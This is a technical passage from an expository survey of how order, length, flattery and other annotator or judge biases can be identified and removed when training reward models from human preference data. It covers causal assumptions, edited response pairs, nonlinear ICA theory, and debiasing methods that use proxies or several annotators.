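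The order effect doesn't seem to be fixed for a given judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates an effect of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the SummEval summaries, a strong preference for the second response. Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on debiasing judges, obtained +0.05 for the same model on short factual answers. They also found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the second response, whereas in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. These studies used different instructions as well as different tasks, so the cause is unclear. But the effect also varied within *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose judges leaned towards the first response about three times as strongly when rating relevance as when rating naturalness. A designer should therefore measure g separately for each task.

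### Length, quality and overlap

A designer can put either response first, but can't vary the length of an existing response without changing its text. Longer responses may also differ from shorter ones in accuracy, topic or who asked for them. If any of these affects both the length of a response and annotators' choices, it *confounds* the effect of length.

Suppose experts have graded some responses as good or bad. All the good ones are long, all the bad ones are short, and annotators choose the good one 88% of the time. The log-odds of 2 are the sum of the effects of quality and length, and the data determine only this sum. Now suppose the designer finds some good short responses and some bad long ones, and annotators choose between these equally often. The effect of quality minus the effect of length is then 0, so each effect is 1. The arithmetic is the same as for order. This method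 requires *overlap*, meaning that both long and short responses occur at each level of quality.

Regression adjustment applies this idea to ordinary data by adding a term for the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model. In Liu and colleagues' version, each score belongs to a language model rather than to an individual response. A model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt while its score stays the same, so a length coefficient can be estimated from the data. This assumes that a model's longer answers are no better, relative to its competitors' answers, than its shorter ones. If models write longer answers on prompts they answer better, the coefficient will include some real quality, and subtracting it will penalise good answers. The same applies to coefficients for style features such as headings or lists.

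Liu and colleagues also include a term for judges that favour models from their own family, and they show how identification can then fail. Suppose there are two models from different families and one judge from each family, and each judge picks each model half the time. The models may be equally good, or the first may be better by 1 in log-odds while its own family's judge underrates it by 1 and the other judge overrates the second model by 1. A judge from a third family would distinguish these cases, because it would choose the first model 50% of the time in one and 73% in the other. This works only if the third judge is not biased towards either family.

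### Treating responses as treatments in a trial

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the general conditions in the language of medical trials. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the annotator's choice is the outcome. The aim is to predict what people would choose if they saw a pair that nobody has shown them. In a drug trial, every treatment must have some chance of being given. No dataset can include every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace texts with their features, such as truthfulness or tone. They make four assumptions:

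- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the annotator would make on seeing those texts.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Which texts people see is unrelated to how they would choose.
- **Latent sufficiency.** The features capture everything about the texts that affects the scores people give them.
- **Latent positivity.** Every combination of features has some chance of occurring. This is the overlap condition again.

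They prove that the average choice on a new pair then equals the average choice on recorded pairs with the same features. The result concerns choices, so it doesn't separate the intended preference from bias. If annotators reward length, length is one of the features, and the method will correctly predict that they will keep rewarding it. The theorem also takes the features as given, and learning them from text is much harder.

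Weak overlap causes problems even when the theorem applies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and simulated choices from a score that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two features, and tested them on new pairs. Some of these resembled the training pairs, while in others one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

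| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only conflicting pairs show which feature matters more, and they become rarer as the correlation rises. If the differences in the two features are normally distributed, half of all pairs conflict at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this is a problem of limited data, because conflicting pairs still occur. Identification would fail only at a correlation of 1. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. A designer who tested only on similar pairs would hardly notice the damage.

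Their other experiment concerns confounding by users' own objectives, which they say earlier work on preference learning had not addressed. Many datasets record the choices of people who wrote their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and may also like jargon more than other people do. Training a reward model on their choices can't establish whether lay users would like the same answers.

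In HH-RLHF, annotators testing for helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, while those testing for harmlessness tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the type of prompt was correlated with the objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added synthetic labels, in which each type of prompt also had judgements for the other objective. They varied how often prompt and objective matched, and gave the reward models the objective for each judgement as an input.

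When prompt and objective matched in half the training examples, a standard reward model was right on 60.0% of test pairs in which they did not match. When they matched in all the training examples, its accuracy on those test pairs was 54.9%. Two other designs, one with a separate output for each objective and one that also discouraged the network from encoding the type of prompt, helped at intermediate levels of matching. At 90% matching, the second design reached 58.9%, against 55.9% for the standard model. With no mismatched examples, it scored 53.5%, slightly worse than the standard model, so improving the network couldn't make up for the missing comparisons. Real datasets are harder because they usually don't record the user's objective.

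### Editing one feature at a time

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that designers deliberately create overlap by generating pairs that differ in a single feature, rather than relying on whatever responses are available. In the earlier example of three responses of 100, 200 and 300 words, any division of the scores between quality and length fitted the data. Suppose that an editor adds a hundred words to a response without changing its content, and that annotators choose the longer version 62% of the time after correction for order. The length effect is then 0.5 in log-odds. If it is the same for every response, t = 0.5, and only the row of that table with qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1 still fits the data.

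Xu and colleagues tried this with four model judges and sets of 40 answers, each in a terse and an elaborate version. The length coefficient was again undetermined when every version was given its own quality. When the two versions of an answer shared one quality, moving the coefficient by 1 from its best estimate could reduce the log-likelihood by about 173, which is overwhelming evidence against the changed value. Both analyses used the same comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the assumption that the two versions were equally good.

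The result also depends on how the editor adds the words, so there may be no single effect of length to measure. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version in every pair with equal content but marked down answers padded with obvious filler.

Language models now do most of this editing, and they change more than the designer asks. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whatever feature it is supposed to be changing. They therefore rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a positive tone and 2 points for correct spelling, and the original is a positive review with typing errors, which scores 1. Rewritten to be negative, the review has no errors and scores 2, so comparing it with the original makes a positive tone seem to lower the score by 1 point. Rewritten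 again to be positive, it scores 3. The difference between the two rewrites, 3 − 2 = 1, is the correct effect of a positive tone.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to that of the target feature. They designed the method to measure reward models, but annotators could compare the two rewrites as well. Length tends to violate the first condition, because a model asked to lengthen an answer tends to add facts and a model asked to shorten one tends to drop them, so these changes would not cancel.

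Other researchers train reward models on edited pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asked a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of them. A clearer answer may also be longer, so a reward model trained only on these pairs could still learn to score longer answers higher. They also placed pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. Neither answer helps with that question, so the reward model learns to ignore their remaining differences, such as length.

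With Gemma-2-9B as the base, their reward model was right on 87.8% of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training. It did slightly worse on the easy chat questions. It beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that leave the meaning unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues also tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, but they warn that paraphrasing can alter the content. If the paraphrase loses an important caveat, labelling the pair a tie trains the reward model to treat the caveat as worthless.

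*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote rejected responses to add length, jargon or vagueness, kept the other response labeled as better, and reported reductions in all three biases without a loss of quality.

In both methods, the researchers label the edited pairs themselves instead of asking annotators to compare them. They assume that answers should be rewarded for accuracy but not for jargon. This can produce a better reward model, but the improvement comes from the researchers' existing beliefs about good answers, not from identifying what annotators value.

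### When an effect on choices is a bias

An experiment identifies how much a feature changes annotators' choices. For order, that is enough to call the effect a bias. Both orders contain the same two texts, and a response can't become more accurate or more useful by coming first. (The corrected preference q still contains every other bias, including any liking for length.)

A longer answer may be better because it says more. Suppose two editors each add a hundred words to an answer about a medicine. One repeats the advice in grander language, and the other lists the drugs that are dangerous to take with the medicine. If annotators choose the longer version 62% of the time in both cases, the two experiments measure the same effect, but most designers would subtract the first as bias and keep the second as part of the intended preference. Holding the content fixed rules out the second edit,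 but the designer must still decide whether to credit other changes, such as fuller wording that beginners find easier to follow.

Xu and colleagues propose a practical check for this decision. The designer collects a few trusted comparisons and applies a length correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected ones. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no correction passed the check in 6,000 trials where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But with 40, only 59% of warranted corrections passed. The trusted comparisons have to come from people, or from a stronger model, whose judgement the designer has already decided to accept.

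## A measured bias and the latent factors of a text

A designer who can neither swap nor edit responses can often still measure something related to the bias, such as the number of words or whether a response opens by agreeing with the user. This measurement, called a *proxy*, varies with a *bias factor*, a feature of the response that affects choices only through bias. The designer can then try to find the features unrelated to the proxy and train the reward model on those alone.

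These features are *latent variables*, meaning they shape the text but nobody records them. Statisticians have long studied when latent variables can be recovered, and the answer depends on how they combine to produce the data.

### Factors that combine linearly

Suppose each response has two independent factors, accuracy s₁ and wordiness s₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer sees only two measurements, each a weighted sum of the factors with unknown weights. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is a way to recover the factors from such measurements. Engineers use it, for example, to separate mixed signals recorded by several sensors.

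Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why the task is impossible when the factors are Gaussian, meaning that they follow the normal bell curve. The joint density of two such factors depends only on the distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every angle. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

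These are also independent Gaussian factors with variance 1, and with different weights they produce the same measurements. The designer therefore can't tell whether the underlying factors are accuracy and wordiness or their sum and difference. A reward model that used u₁ as its measure of quality would reward wordiness as much as accuracy.

Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Suppose each factor is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The four combinations are the corners of a square. After the rotation, u₁ can be √2, 0 or −√2. If u₁ is √2, u₂ must be 0, but if u₁ is 0, u₂ must be √2 or −√2. The rotated factors are uncorrelated but not independent, so the designer can reject them.

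Under the general theorem, linear ICA identifies independent factors, up to their order, sign and scale, if at most one is Gaussian and the mixing is invertible. In Hyvärinen and colleagues' proof, the logarithm of the joint density is a sum of separate functions, one for each factor. A Gaussian factor's function has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of any other factor's function varies from point to point, and this variation is consistent with only one set of axes.

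### When the mixing is nonlinear

The factors of a text can interact, so a text is not a weighted sum of them. For example, wordiness might matter more in a short answer than in a long one, or change how an error reads. If the mixing can be any invertible function, the problem is called nonlinear ICA, and independence is no longer enough to identify the factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof's central construction to Georges Darmois in 1952.

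Let accuracy a and wordiness w be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Neither is Gaussian, so linear ICA could recover them from a linear mixture. Let m = a + w and, for each response, let z be the share of responses with the same m that are less accurate. If m = 0.8, accuracy is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, so a response with an accuracy of 0.2 has z = 0.25. Whatever m is, z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of m. We then replace m with M, the share of all responses with a smaller sum, which is m²/2 for m up to 1.

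| Response | Accuracy a | Wordiness w | M | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor and wordy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Better and brief | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

Like accuracy and wordiness, M and z are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and together they determine a and w. The two pairs of factors are therefore observationally equivalent. But M is the same for both responses in the table, because it adds wordiness to accuracy.

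Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that many neural networks that learn latent factors assume the factors are Gaussian, which brings back the rotation problem as well.

### A recorded variable that shifts the factors

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) restored identification with an *auxiliary variable*, u. This variable, such as the time or a class label, is recorded with each observation and changes how the factors are distributed. The factors must still be independent of one another at each value of u.

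Suppose that a second language model, which tends to ramble, wrote some of the responses in the example. The accuracy of its responses is spread evenly as before, but their wordiness has density 2w, so high values are more common. Accuracy and wordiness are still independent, but M and z are not, since z averages 1/3 among this model's responses with m = 0.8 and almost 1/2 among those with m close to 2. A designer who looks for factors that are independent within each model's responses will therefore reject M and z.

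Two groups happen to be enough to rule out this false pair, but they might not rule out others. The theorem requires 2n + 1 suitable values of u for n factors, so five for two factors, and u must affect the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. The factors are then identified up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. The designer might recover the cube of accuracy, or its negative, but not a blend of accuracy and wordiness.

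*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory to noisy data and to cases with fewer factors than measurements. It also describes an exception in which the factors are Gaussian and u changes only their averages. A linear blend then remains, because rotated factors are still independent Gaussians with shifted averages. Changes in variance can remove the blend. If wordiness has a variance of 4 in one group and accuracy has a variance of 1, the 45-degree rotation produces factors with a covariance of −1.5. These factors are not independent, so the designer can reject them.

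In a simulation with five factors and 40 groups of 1,000 observations, the method recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95. Three autoencoders that ignored the group labels did not recover the true factors.

These theorems are difficult to apply to language because text is discrete. There are only countably many texts, but a continuous factor has uncountably many values, so the text can't determine the factor exactly. Khemakhem and colleagues originally said that their result also covered discrete data, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations suggest that recovery may still be possible. To use the theorems, one has to idealise the text as something continuous, such as the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it.

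### A theorem for reward models

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, bring this theory to human feedback. They write the prompt and response together as T = g(Z), where Z is the set of latent factors and g is an unknown invertible function. The factors can influence one another, so they needn't be independent. The proxy S divides them into two groups:

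- Z_S contains the factors that depend on the proxy.
- Z_C contains the factors that are independent of it.

Ng and colleagues call Z_C "bias-free", though only relative to S. They aim to learn a representation that is an invertible transformation of Z_C. This representation may blend accuracy with clarity, but it must contain everything in Z_C and nothing from Z_S. Blending within Z_C does no harm, because a sufficiently flexible reward model can undo it.

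By their Theorem 1, Z_C is identified in this sense if the proxy has a rich enough effect. This means that for every event that depends at least partly on the factors in Z_S, there are two values of the proxy that give the event different probabilities.

Suppose that 60% of responses are accurate, whatever the proxy's value. 90% of responses flatter the user when the proxy is 1, and 20% do when it is 0. Flattery is unrelated to accuracy. The table shows how often four possible yes-or-no factors would be present.

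| Possible factor | Proxy is 1 | Proxy is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 60% | 60% |
| Flattering | 90% | 20% |
| Accurate, flattering or both | 96% | 68% |
| Accurate or flattering, but not both | 42% | 56% |

Accuracy is unaffected by the proxy, and every factor that involves flattery changes with the proxy, so the condition holds. The designer can therefore recover accuracy, but not which of its two values means "accurate". The designer can use the comparisons to determine which value that is.

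If only half of the responses were accurate, both percentages in the last row would be 50%. The condition would then fail, because "accurate or flattering, but not both" would be as independent of the proxy as accuracy itself. A designer who learned this factor would group flattering wrong answers with plain correct ones.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the learned factors are independent of the proxy but depend on Z_S. Each range the learned factors can fall in corresponds to an event about the true factors, and independence means the probability of that event is the same for every value of the proxy. But if the learned factors depend on Z_S, at least one of these events does too, and under the condition its probability must change with the proxy. The learned factors therefore depend only on Z_C. They also retain all the information in Z_C, because the full learned representation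 is an invertible transformation of Z and has the right number of factors in each group.

Ng and colleagues say that two values of the proxy are enough. An earlier theorem that they build on recovered each bias factor separately and needed seven values for three bias factors. They need fewer because they recover Z_C as a block. However, if the bias factors are continuous, no pair of values can satisfy the condition as they state it. Suppose wordiness is normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for one value of the proxy and mean 1 for the other. The event that wordiness lies between 0 and 1 depends only on wordiness, yet its probability is 34% in both cases. Such an event exists for any two continuous distributions. The proof uses only events that the learned factors can define, so a weaker condition would be enough. A designer can't check either condition directly, because both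 involve factors that nobody observes.

### Learning the factors, then the preference

The theorem leads to a method with two stages. In the first, Ng and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the text from them. They divide these numbers into one group for Z_C and another for Z_S. Training balances three aims:

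- The numbers should contain enough information to reconstruct the text.
- Their distribution should fit a model in which only the Z_S group changes directly with the proxy.
- The Z_C group should be statistically independent of the proxy.

In theory, the first two aims are enough with unlimited data, but the researchers found that the third helped when samples were limited. The encoder uses BERT and the decoder uses GPT-2, both small language models by current standards.

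The first stage separates the factors using the relationship between the texts and the proxy, without the annotators' choices. The second stage is ordinary reward modelling, with the Z_C numbers as input instead of the text.

The researchers first tested the method on synthetic data with a two-valued proxy and 20,000 samples for each value. They measured how well the learned Z_C predicted the true Z_C and vice versa. The average R², the share of variance explained, was 0.83 out of a possible 1. This is decent evidence that the autoencoder can find the right factors when the data follow the assumed model.

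The tests on text used two artificial biases. For *agreement bias*, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a right or wrong answer, with the correct response always labelled as better. They added "Yes, you are right" to 80% of the better responses where the user was right, and to 20% of the worse responses where the user was wrong. In the test data, they varied the 80% figure between 10% and 80%.

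The *concept bias* experiment used shoe reviews. The task was to label a review as positive or negative, and the correct label was always the preferred response. In training, positive reviews were associated with colour and negative ones with size. The tests weakened or reversed this association.

The table gives each reward model's accuracy on its worst test set.

| Reward model | Agreement bias | Concept bias |
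| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Plain reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Model with a penalty for depending on the bias | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

When the association changed, the plain model did worse than random scores and the new method did better, though its accuracies of 0.60 and 0.63 are still low. A further experiment on the shoe reviews suggests that most of the gain came from using the autoencoder's representation as a whole, not from removing Z_S. A reward model trained on all the autoencoder's numbers, including Z_S, had a worst-case accuracy of 0.55, which accounts for 24 of the 29 percentage points gained over the plain model. Removing Z_S added only the other 5, though it also reduced a separate measure of reliance on the concept from 0.42 to 0.15.

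The biases were also artificial in a more important way, because the preferred response was always the correct one. No annotator ever chose a worse response for being agreeable. The experiments therefore test whether a reward model avoids a misleading pattern in correctly labelled data, not whether it can recover the intended preference from biased choices.

The training data also conflict with the theorem. If the two kinds of question about the user's opinion are equally common, 80% of the responses with the added phrase are correct, against 40% of those without it. If the phrase is the proxy, correctness depends on it, so correctness belongs in Z_S and the method should discard it. The shoe reviews reproduce the balanced case from the flattery example. Each review appears once with the right label and once with the wrong one, so "the label is right" and "the label says positive" are equally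 unrelated to the concept. The method did well anyway, and the theorem doesn't explain these results. The reason may be that the method only penalises dependence on the proxy and doesn't forbid it.

### What goes out and what stays in

The problem with correctness in the agreement experiment is general, because the theorem sorts factors by whether they vary with the proxy, not by whether the designer wants to reward them. If the proxy is word count and thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is in Z_S, and discarding Z_S removes useful content along with the padding. A designer who wants to reward thoroughness would need a proxy that varies with padding alone.

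The opposite error is to keep too much. If annotators also like a confident tone, and tone is unrelated to word count, then tone is in Z_C, and the reward model will learn to reward a confident tone just as it does accuracy. The designer can add a proxy for tone, but only after suspecting that tone is a problem. Ng and colleagues also prove a theorem that uses differences between annotators instead of a proxy.

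Even if Z_C contains exactly the factors that the designer wants, the reward model may combine them in the wrong proportions. This can happen when an intended factor influences a bias factor, which the theorem permits. Suppose a developer tells a language model to sound confident on a random half of requests, and uses this instruction as the proxy. Clear answers also sound more confident, so

confidence = clarity + e,

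where e depends on the instruction but is unrelated to accuracy or clarity. The intended score is 2 × accuracy + clarity, and annotators add a bias of 2 × confidence. Their choices then follow

2 × accuracy + clarity + 2 × (clarity + e) = 2 × accuracy + 3 × clarity + 2e.

The reward model's only inputs are accuracy and clarity. The term e acts as noise, which makes the choices less consistent but doesn't favour either factor. The model therefore learns to give clarity one and a half times the weight of accuracy, when clarity should get half the weight. If one response has one unit of accuracy and no clarity, and another has the reverse, their intended scores are 2 and 1, so the accurate response should rank higher. Their learned scores are in the ratio 2 to 3, so the model ranks the clear but inaccurate response higher. This bias comes from the labels, since the input contains no bias factor.

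Economists call this omitted-variable bias and usually correct it with regression adjustment. If the reward model also had confidence as an input, it could learn weights of 2, 1 and 2 for accuracy, clarity and confidence. The designer could then hold confidence constant when scoring responses, which would leave the intended score. But Theorem 1 doesn't identify the bias factors. The autoencoder might represent the bias by e instead of confidence, because either one combined with clarity contains the same information. If the designer held e constant, the weights would be wrong again.

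If the proxy were a measurement of confidence instead of the instruction, the outcome would be no better. Clear answers would score higher on the measurement, so clarity would depend on the proxy and the method would discard it. Ng and colleagues draw the proxy as a cause of the bias factors, but response length, which they give as an example, is measured from the finished text.

### Several environments in place of a proxy

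Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prove a similar theorem for comparisons from several *environments*, such as different websites. The environment replaces the proxy. The theorem requires the distribution of the spurious factors to change between environments while the link between the intended factors and the reward stays the same. Its variability condition is almost identical to that of Ng and colleagues, and the first half of the proof uses the same argument.

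The second half uses the reward. Yang and colleagues assume that the learned representation predicts the reward as well as the full text does, and that the intended factors are the most compressed summary of the text that predicts it equally well. The representation must then be an invertible transformation of the intended factors. The assumption about compression is restrictive. If accuracy and clarity affect the reward only through the score 2 × accuracy + clarity, the most compressed summary is that score. The theorem would then recover the score but not the two factors behind it, although a reward model needs only the score.

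The main difficulty is the assumption that the reward doesn't depend on the spurious factors once the intended ones are fixed. If "reward" means what the annotators' choices reveal, this rules out annotator bias from the start. Suppose a confident tone sways annotators and is more common in some environments than others. A representation that includes tone changes with the environment, and one that omits it predicts the choices less well, so no representation meets both requirements. If tone is equally common everywhere, nothing in the data distinguishes it from an intended factor. If "reward" instead means the intended preference, the assumption is reasonable, but the designer has no record of that preference to learn from.

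The method in the same paper divides a language model's representation of the text into a part that determines the score and a part that should be irrelevant, without using environment labels. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the annotators' choices from the irrelevant part, while the representation is trained to make this harder. If annotators favour a certain phrase, the phrase helps predict their choices, so training pushes it out of the irrelevant part. The only place left for it is the part that determines the score, where a bias does the most damage.

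The method nonetheless performed well. Yang and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. In the test data, they added the words to 30% of each. A standard reward model trained on the altered data was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 percentage points lower than when it was trained on the original data. The new method was 70.6% accurate, a drop of 1.7 points. In another test, they replaced the final answer in correct solutions to maths problems with a wrong one. The new method gave the altered solution a lower score than the original in 86% of cases, against 65% for the standard model.

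These useful improvements may come partly from the method's limit on how much information the scoring part can hold. But in the training data, the added phrase predicted the annotators' choices, just as a real sign of quality would. Without environment labels, the method lacked the kind of information the theorem uses to tell the two apart.

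## Several annotators with different biases

A designer without a proxy can still compare annotators with one another. If one annotator likes a cheerful tone, another likes flattery and both reward accuracy, then accuracy seems the most likely of the three to be part of the intended preference. Ng and colleagues formalize this idea as a theorem, treating whatever every annotator responds to as intended and whatever only some respond to as bias.

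### The factors that annotators share

Suppose each response has n latent factors, and each annotator gives it a numerical reward:

reward = w₁ × factor 1 + … + wₙ × factor n + noise.

The factors are the same for everyone, but each annotator has their own weights. A weight of zero means the annotator ignores that factor. The designer sees the texts and the rewards but not the factors or the weights.

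In Ng and colleagues' example there are five factors. One annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and the other uses factors 3 to 5, so they share factors 3 and 4. To make this concrete, suppose Ana and Ben reward responses as follows, leaving out the noise:

Ana = tone + formatting + 2 × accuracy + clarity

Ben = 2 × accuracy + clarity + flattery.

The designer could describe the same rewards with different factors. Let u = accuracy + tone, and use u in place of accuracy. Then

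Ana = −tone + formatting + 2u + clarity

Ben = −2 × tone + 2u + clarity + flattery.

The rewards haven't changed, but Ben now needs four factors instead of three. The theorem relies on *sparsity*, the assumption that each annotator uses only some of the factors. It restricts the search to descriptions in which no annotator uses more factors than they really do, which rules out u.

Sparsity doesn't rule out replacing accuracy with v = accuracy + clarity. Ana's reward becomes tone + formatting + 2v − clarity and Ben's becomes 2v − clarity + flattery, so neither has more factors than before. Ng and colleagues' Theorem 2 therefore recovers the shared factors only as a block, as their theorem for proxies does. Here the block contains accuracy and clarity but not tone, formatting or flattery.

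This block contains exactly the intended factors if every annotator uses all of them and no bias factor influences every annotator (their Corollary 1). The table shows the original example and what happens when each condition fails.

| Case | Ana uses | Ben uses | Recovered as intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | Tone, formatting, accuracy, clarity | Accuracy, clarity, flattery | Accuracy, clarity |
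| Both also like length | Tone, formatting, accuracy, clarity, length | Accuracy, clarity, flattery, length | Accuracy, clarity, length |
| Ben ignores accuracy | Tone, formatting, accuracy, clarity | Clarity, flattery | Clarity |

A reward model trained on the shared factors can learn to reward length when both annotators like it. If Ben ignores accuracy, the method discards it along with tone and flattery. The designer could not detect either mistake from the rewards.

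The theorem depends only on whether each weight is zero, not on its sign. If Ana rewards jargon and Ben penalises it, they share jargon as a factor, so the method treats it as part of the intended preference. An annotator who rates at random uses no factors, so adding one to the panel would leave no shared factors.

### Why two annotators are not enough

With only Ana and Ben, the designer could treat Ana's whole reward as one factor and Ben's as another. Each annotator would then use a single factor, which is as sparse as possible, and the two would share no factor. So Ana and Ben must stand for two kinds of annotator, with many people of each kind using the same factors in different proportions. If someone else of Ana's kind cares three times as much about formatting as about tone, a factor equal to Ana's whole reward can't alone explain that person's ratings.

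Ng and colleagues state four conditions:

- The distribution of an annotator's ratings determines the reward without the noise.
- Responses vary enough to involve all n factors.
- At least n annotators have linearly independent weights, so that no one's weights are a combination of the others'.
- Among annotators who use the same factors, no exact linear relation between the weights, such as accuracy always counting twice as much as clarity, has a positive probability of holding.

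The first three conditions avoid the impossibility result for nonlinear ICA. The factors may be a complicated function of the text, but each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them. With n suitable annotators, the designer can recover the factors from the rewards, up to an unknown linear transformation. Sparsity and the fourth condition then separate the shared factors from the rest.

The factors needn't be independent. If accurate answers also tend to be long, and at least one annotator ignores length, the method can keep accuracy and discard length. Applying the proxy theorem with word count as the proxy would discard both.

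The sparsity argument comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022), which studies models that learn many tasks from the same data. Each task corresponds to an annotator. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues recover every factor separately, up to order and scale, provided that for each factor, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others. A factor that every task uses can't meet this condition, because no task ignores it. Ng and colleagues therefore drop the condition and recover only the shared block.

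Lachapelle and colleagues assume infinitely many tasks, and they show that a few tasks may not be enough to identify the true factors. Suppose there are three factors and three tasks, each giving equal weight to a different pair of factors. They construct three false factors that also explain each task using only two factors, so sparsity doesn't favour the true ones. Ng and colleagues' fourth condition likewise describes a continuous population of annotators, not a fixed panel. A large panel might well be enough, but neither theorem specifies how many tasks or annotators are needed.

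The designer would also need to know how sparse the true model is, because Ng and colleagues' proof limits both the number of factors for each annotator and the number of shared factors to their true values. In practice, Lachapelle and colleagues replace such limits with a penalty for using more factors, and someone has to choose its strength. They point out that prediction on new data is a poor guide to this choice, because blended factors can predict just as well as the true ones. On images of simple 3D shapes, the penalty recovered the factors well at some strengths, even when the factors were strongly correlated.

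### From the theorem to real feedback

Ng and colleagues ran experiments only for the case with a proxy, so they offer no empirical evidence for Theorem 2. The theorem also assumes numerical rewards from identified annotators, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons.

Extending this result to comparisons looks possible. Lachapelle and colleagues allow categorical labels, such as "A won", and the difference between two responses' factors could replace the factors. Differences in how noisy annotators' choices are would only rescale their weights, so a weight of zero would stay zero. But Ng and colleagues don't prove this version, and the designer would still need to know who made each choice.

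Some datasets contain ratings from identified people, such as PRISM, whose participants scored responses from 0 to 100. But the theorem requires that every annotator could have seen every kind of response, which may not hold in the many datasets that let people write their own prompts. It would also fail for the medical experts described by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar if lay users never saw answers similar to the ones the experts saw.

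It takes a lot of data to tell that an annotator ignores a factor. Suppose Ben gives length a weight of 0.05 and compares responses that differ only in length, by one unit. Under Bradley–Terry, he chooses the longer one 51% of the time. An estimate of his weight from 100 such comparisons has a standard error of 0.2, four times the weight itself. A sparsity penalty would probably set such a small weight to zero. That is convenient if the factor is length, but the same penalty would make an annotator who cares slightly about accuracy seem to ignore accuracy.

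Even with the right factors, the designer doesn't yet have a ranking, because annotators can weight the same factors differently. Suppose Ana weights accuracy at 2 and clarity at 1, while Ben weights both at 1. One response has an accuracy of 2 and no clarity, and another has a clarity of 3 and no accuracy. On these two factors, Ana prefers the accurate response by 4 to 3, and Ben prefers the clear one by 3 to 2. Ng and colleagues would next train an ordinary reward model on the recovered factors. Its weights would depend on who made the comparisons, and omitted-variable bias could distort them, as in the proxy case.

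### A common ranking with a few exceptions

An older method looks for agreement in the scores themselves, without recovering any factors. It is the subject of Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best fit a set of comparisons by least squares. The mixed-effects version models annotator u's choice between items i and j as

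(θᵢ + δᵢᵘ) − (θⱼ + δⱼᵘ) + γᵘ + noise.

Here θ is the common score, δᵘ is the annotator's deviation from it, and γᵘ is their tendency to click left or right. Unlike Theorem 2, this model works directly with comparisons.

Without a further assumption, the common score isn't identified, because one can add any amount to an item's θ and subtract it from everyone's δ. For example, five annotators compare responses of 100, 200 and 300 words. Four of them have personal scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the fifth has scores of 2, 1 and 0. Many explanations fit, including these:

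| Common scores | Deviations of the four | Deviations of the fifth | Annotators who deviate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | None | 2, 0, −2 | 1 |
| 0.4, 1, 1.6 | −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 1.6, 0, −1.6 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | −2, 0, 2 | None | 4 |

Xu and colleagues assume that most annotators don't deviate at all, which favours the first row. Their algorithm starts with no deviations and gradually adds them, beginning with the annotators whose choices depart most clearly from the common ranking. It stops when further deviations no longer improve predictions on held-out data. Sparsity here means that few annotators deviate, though those who do may disagree about every item. In Ng and colleagues' theorem, it means few factors per person.

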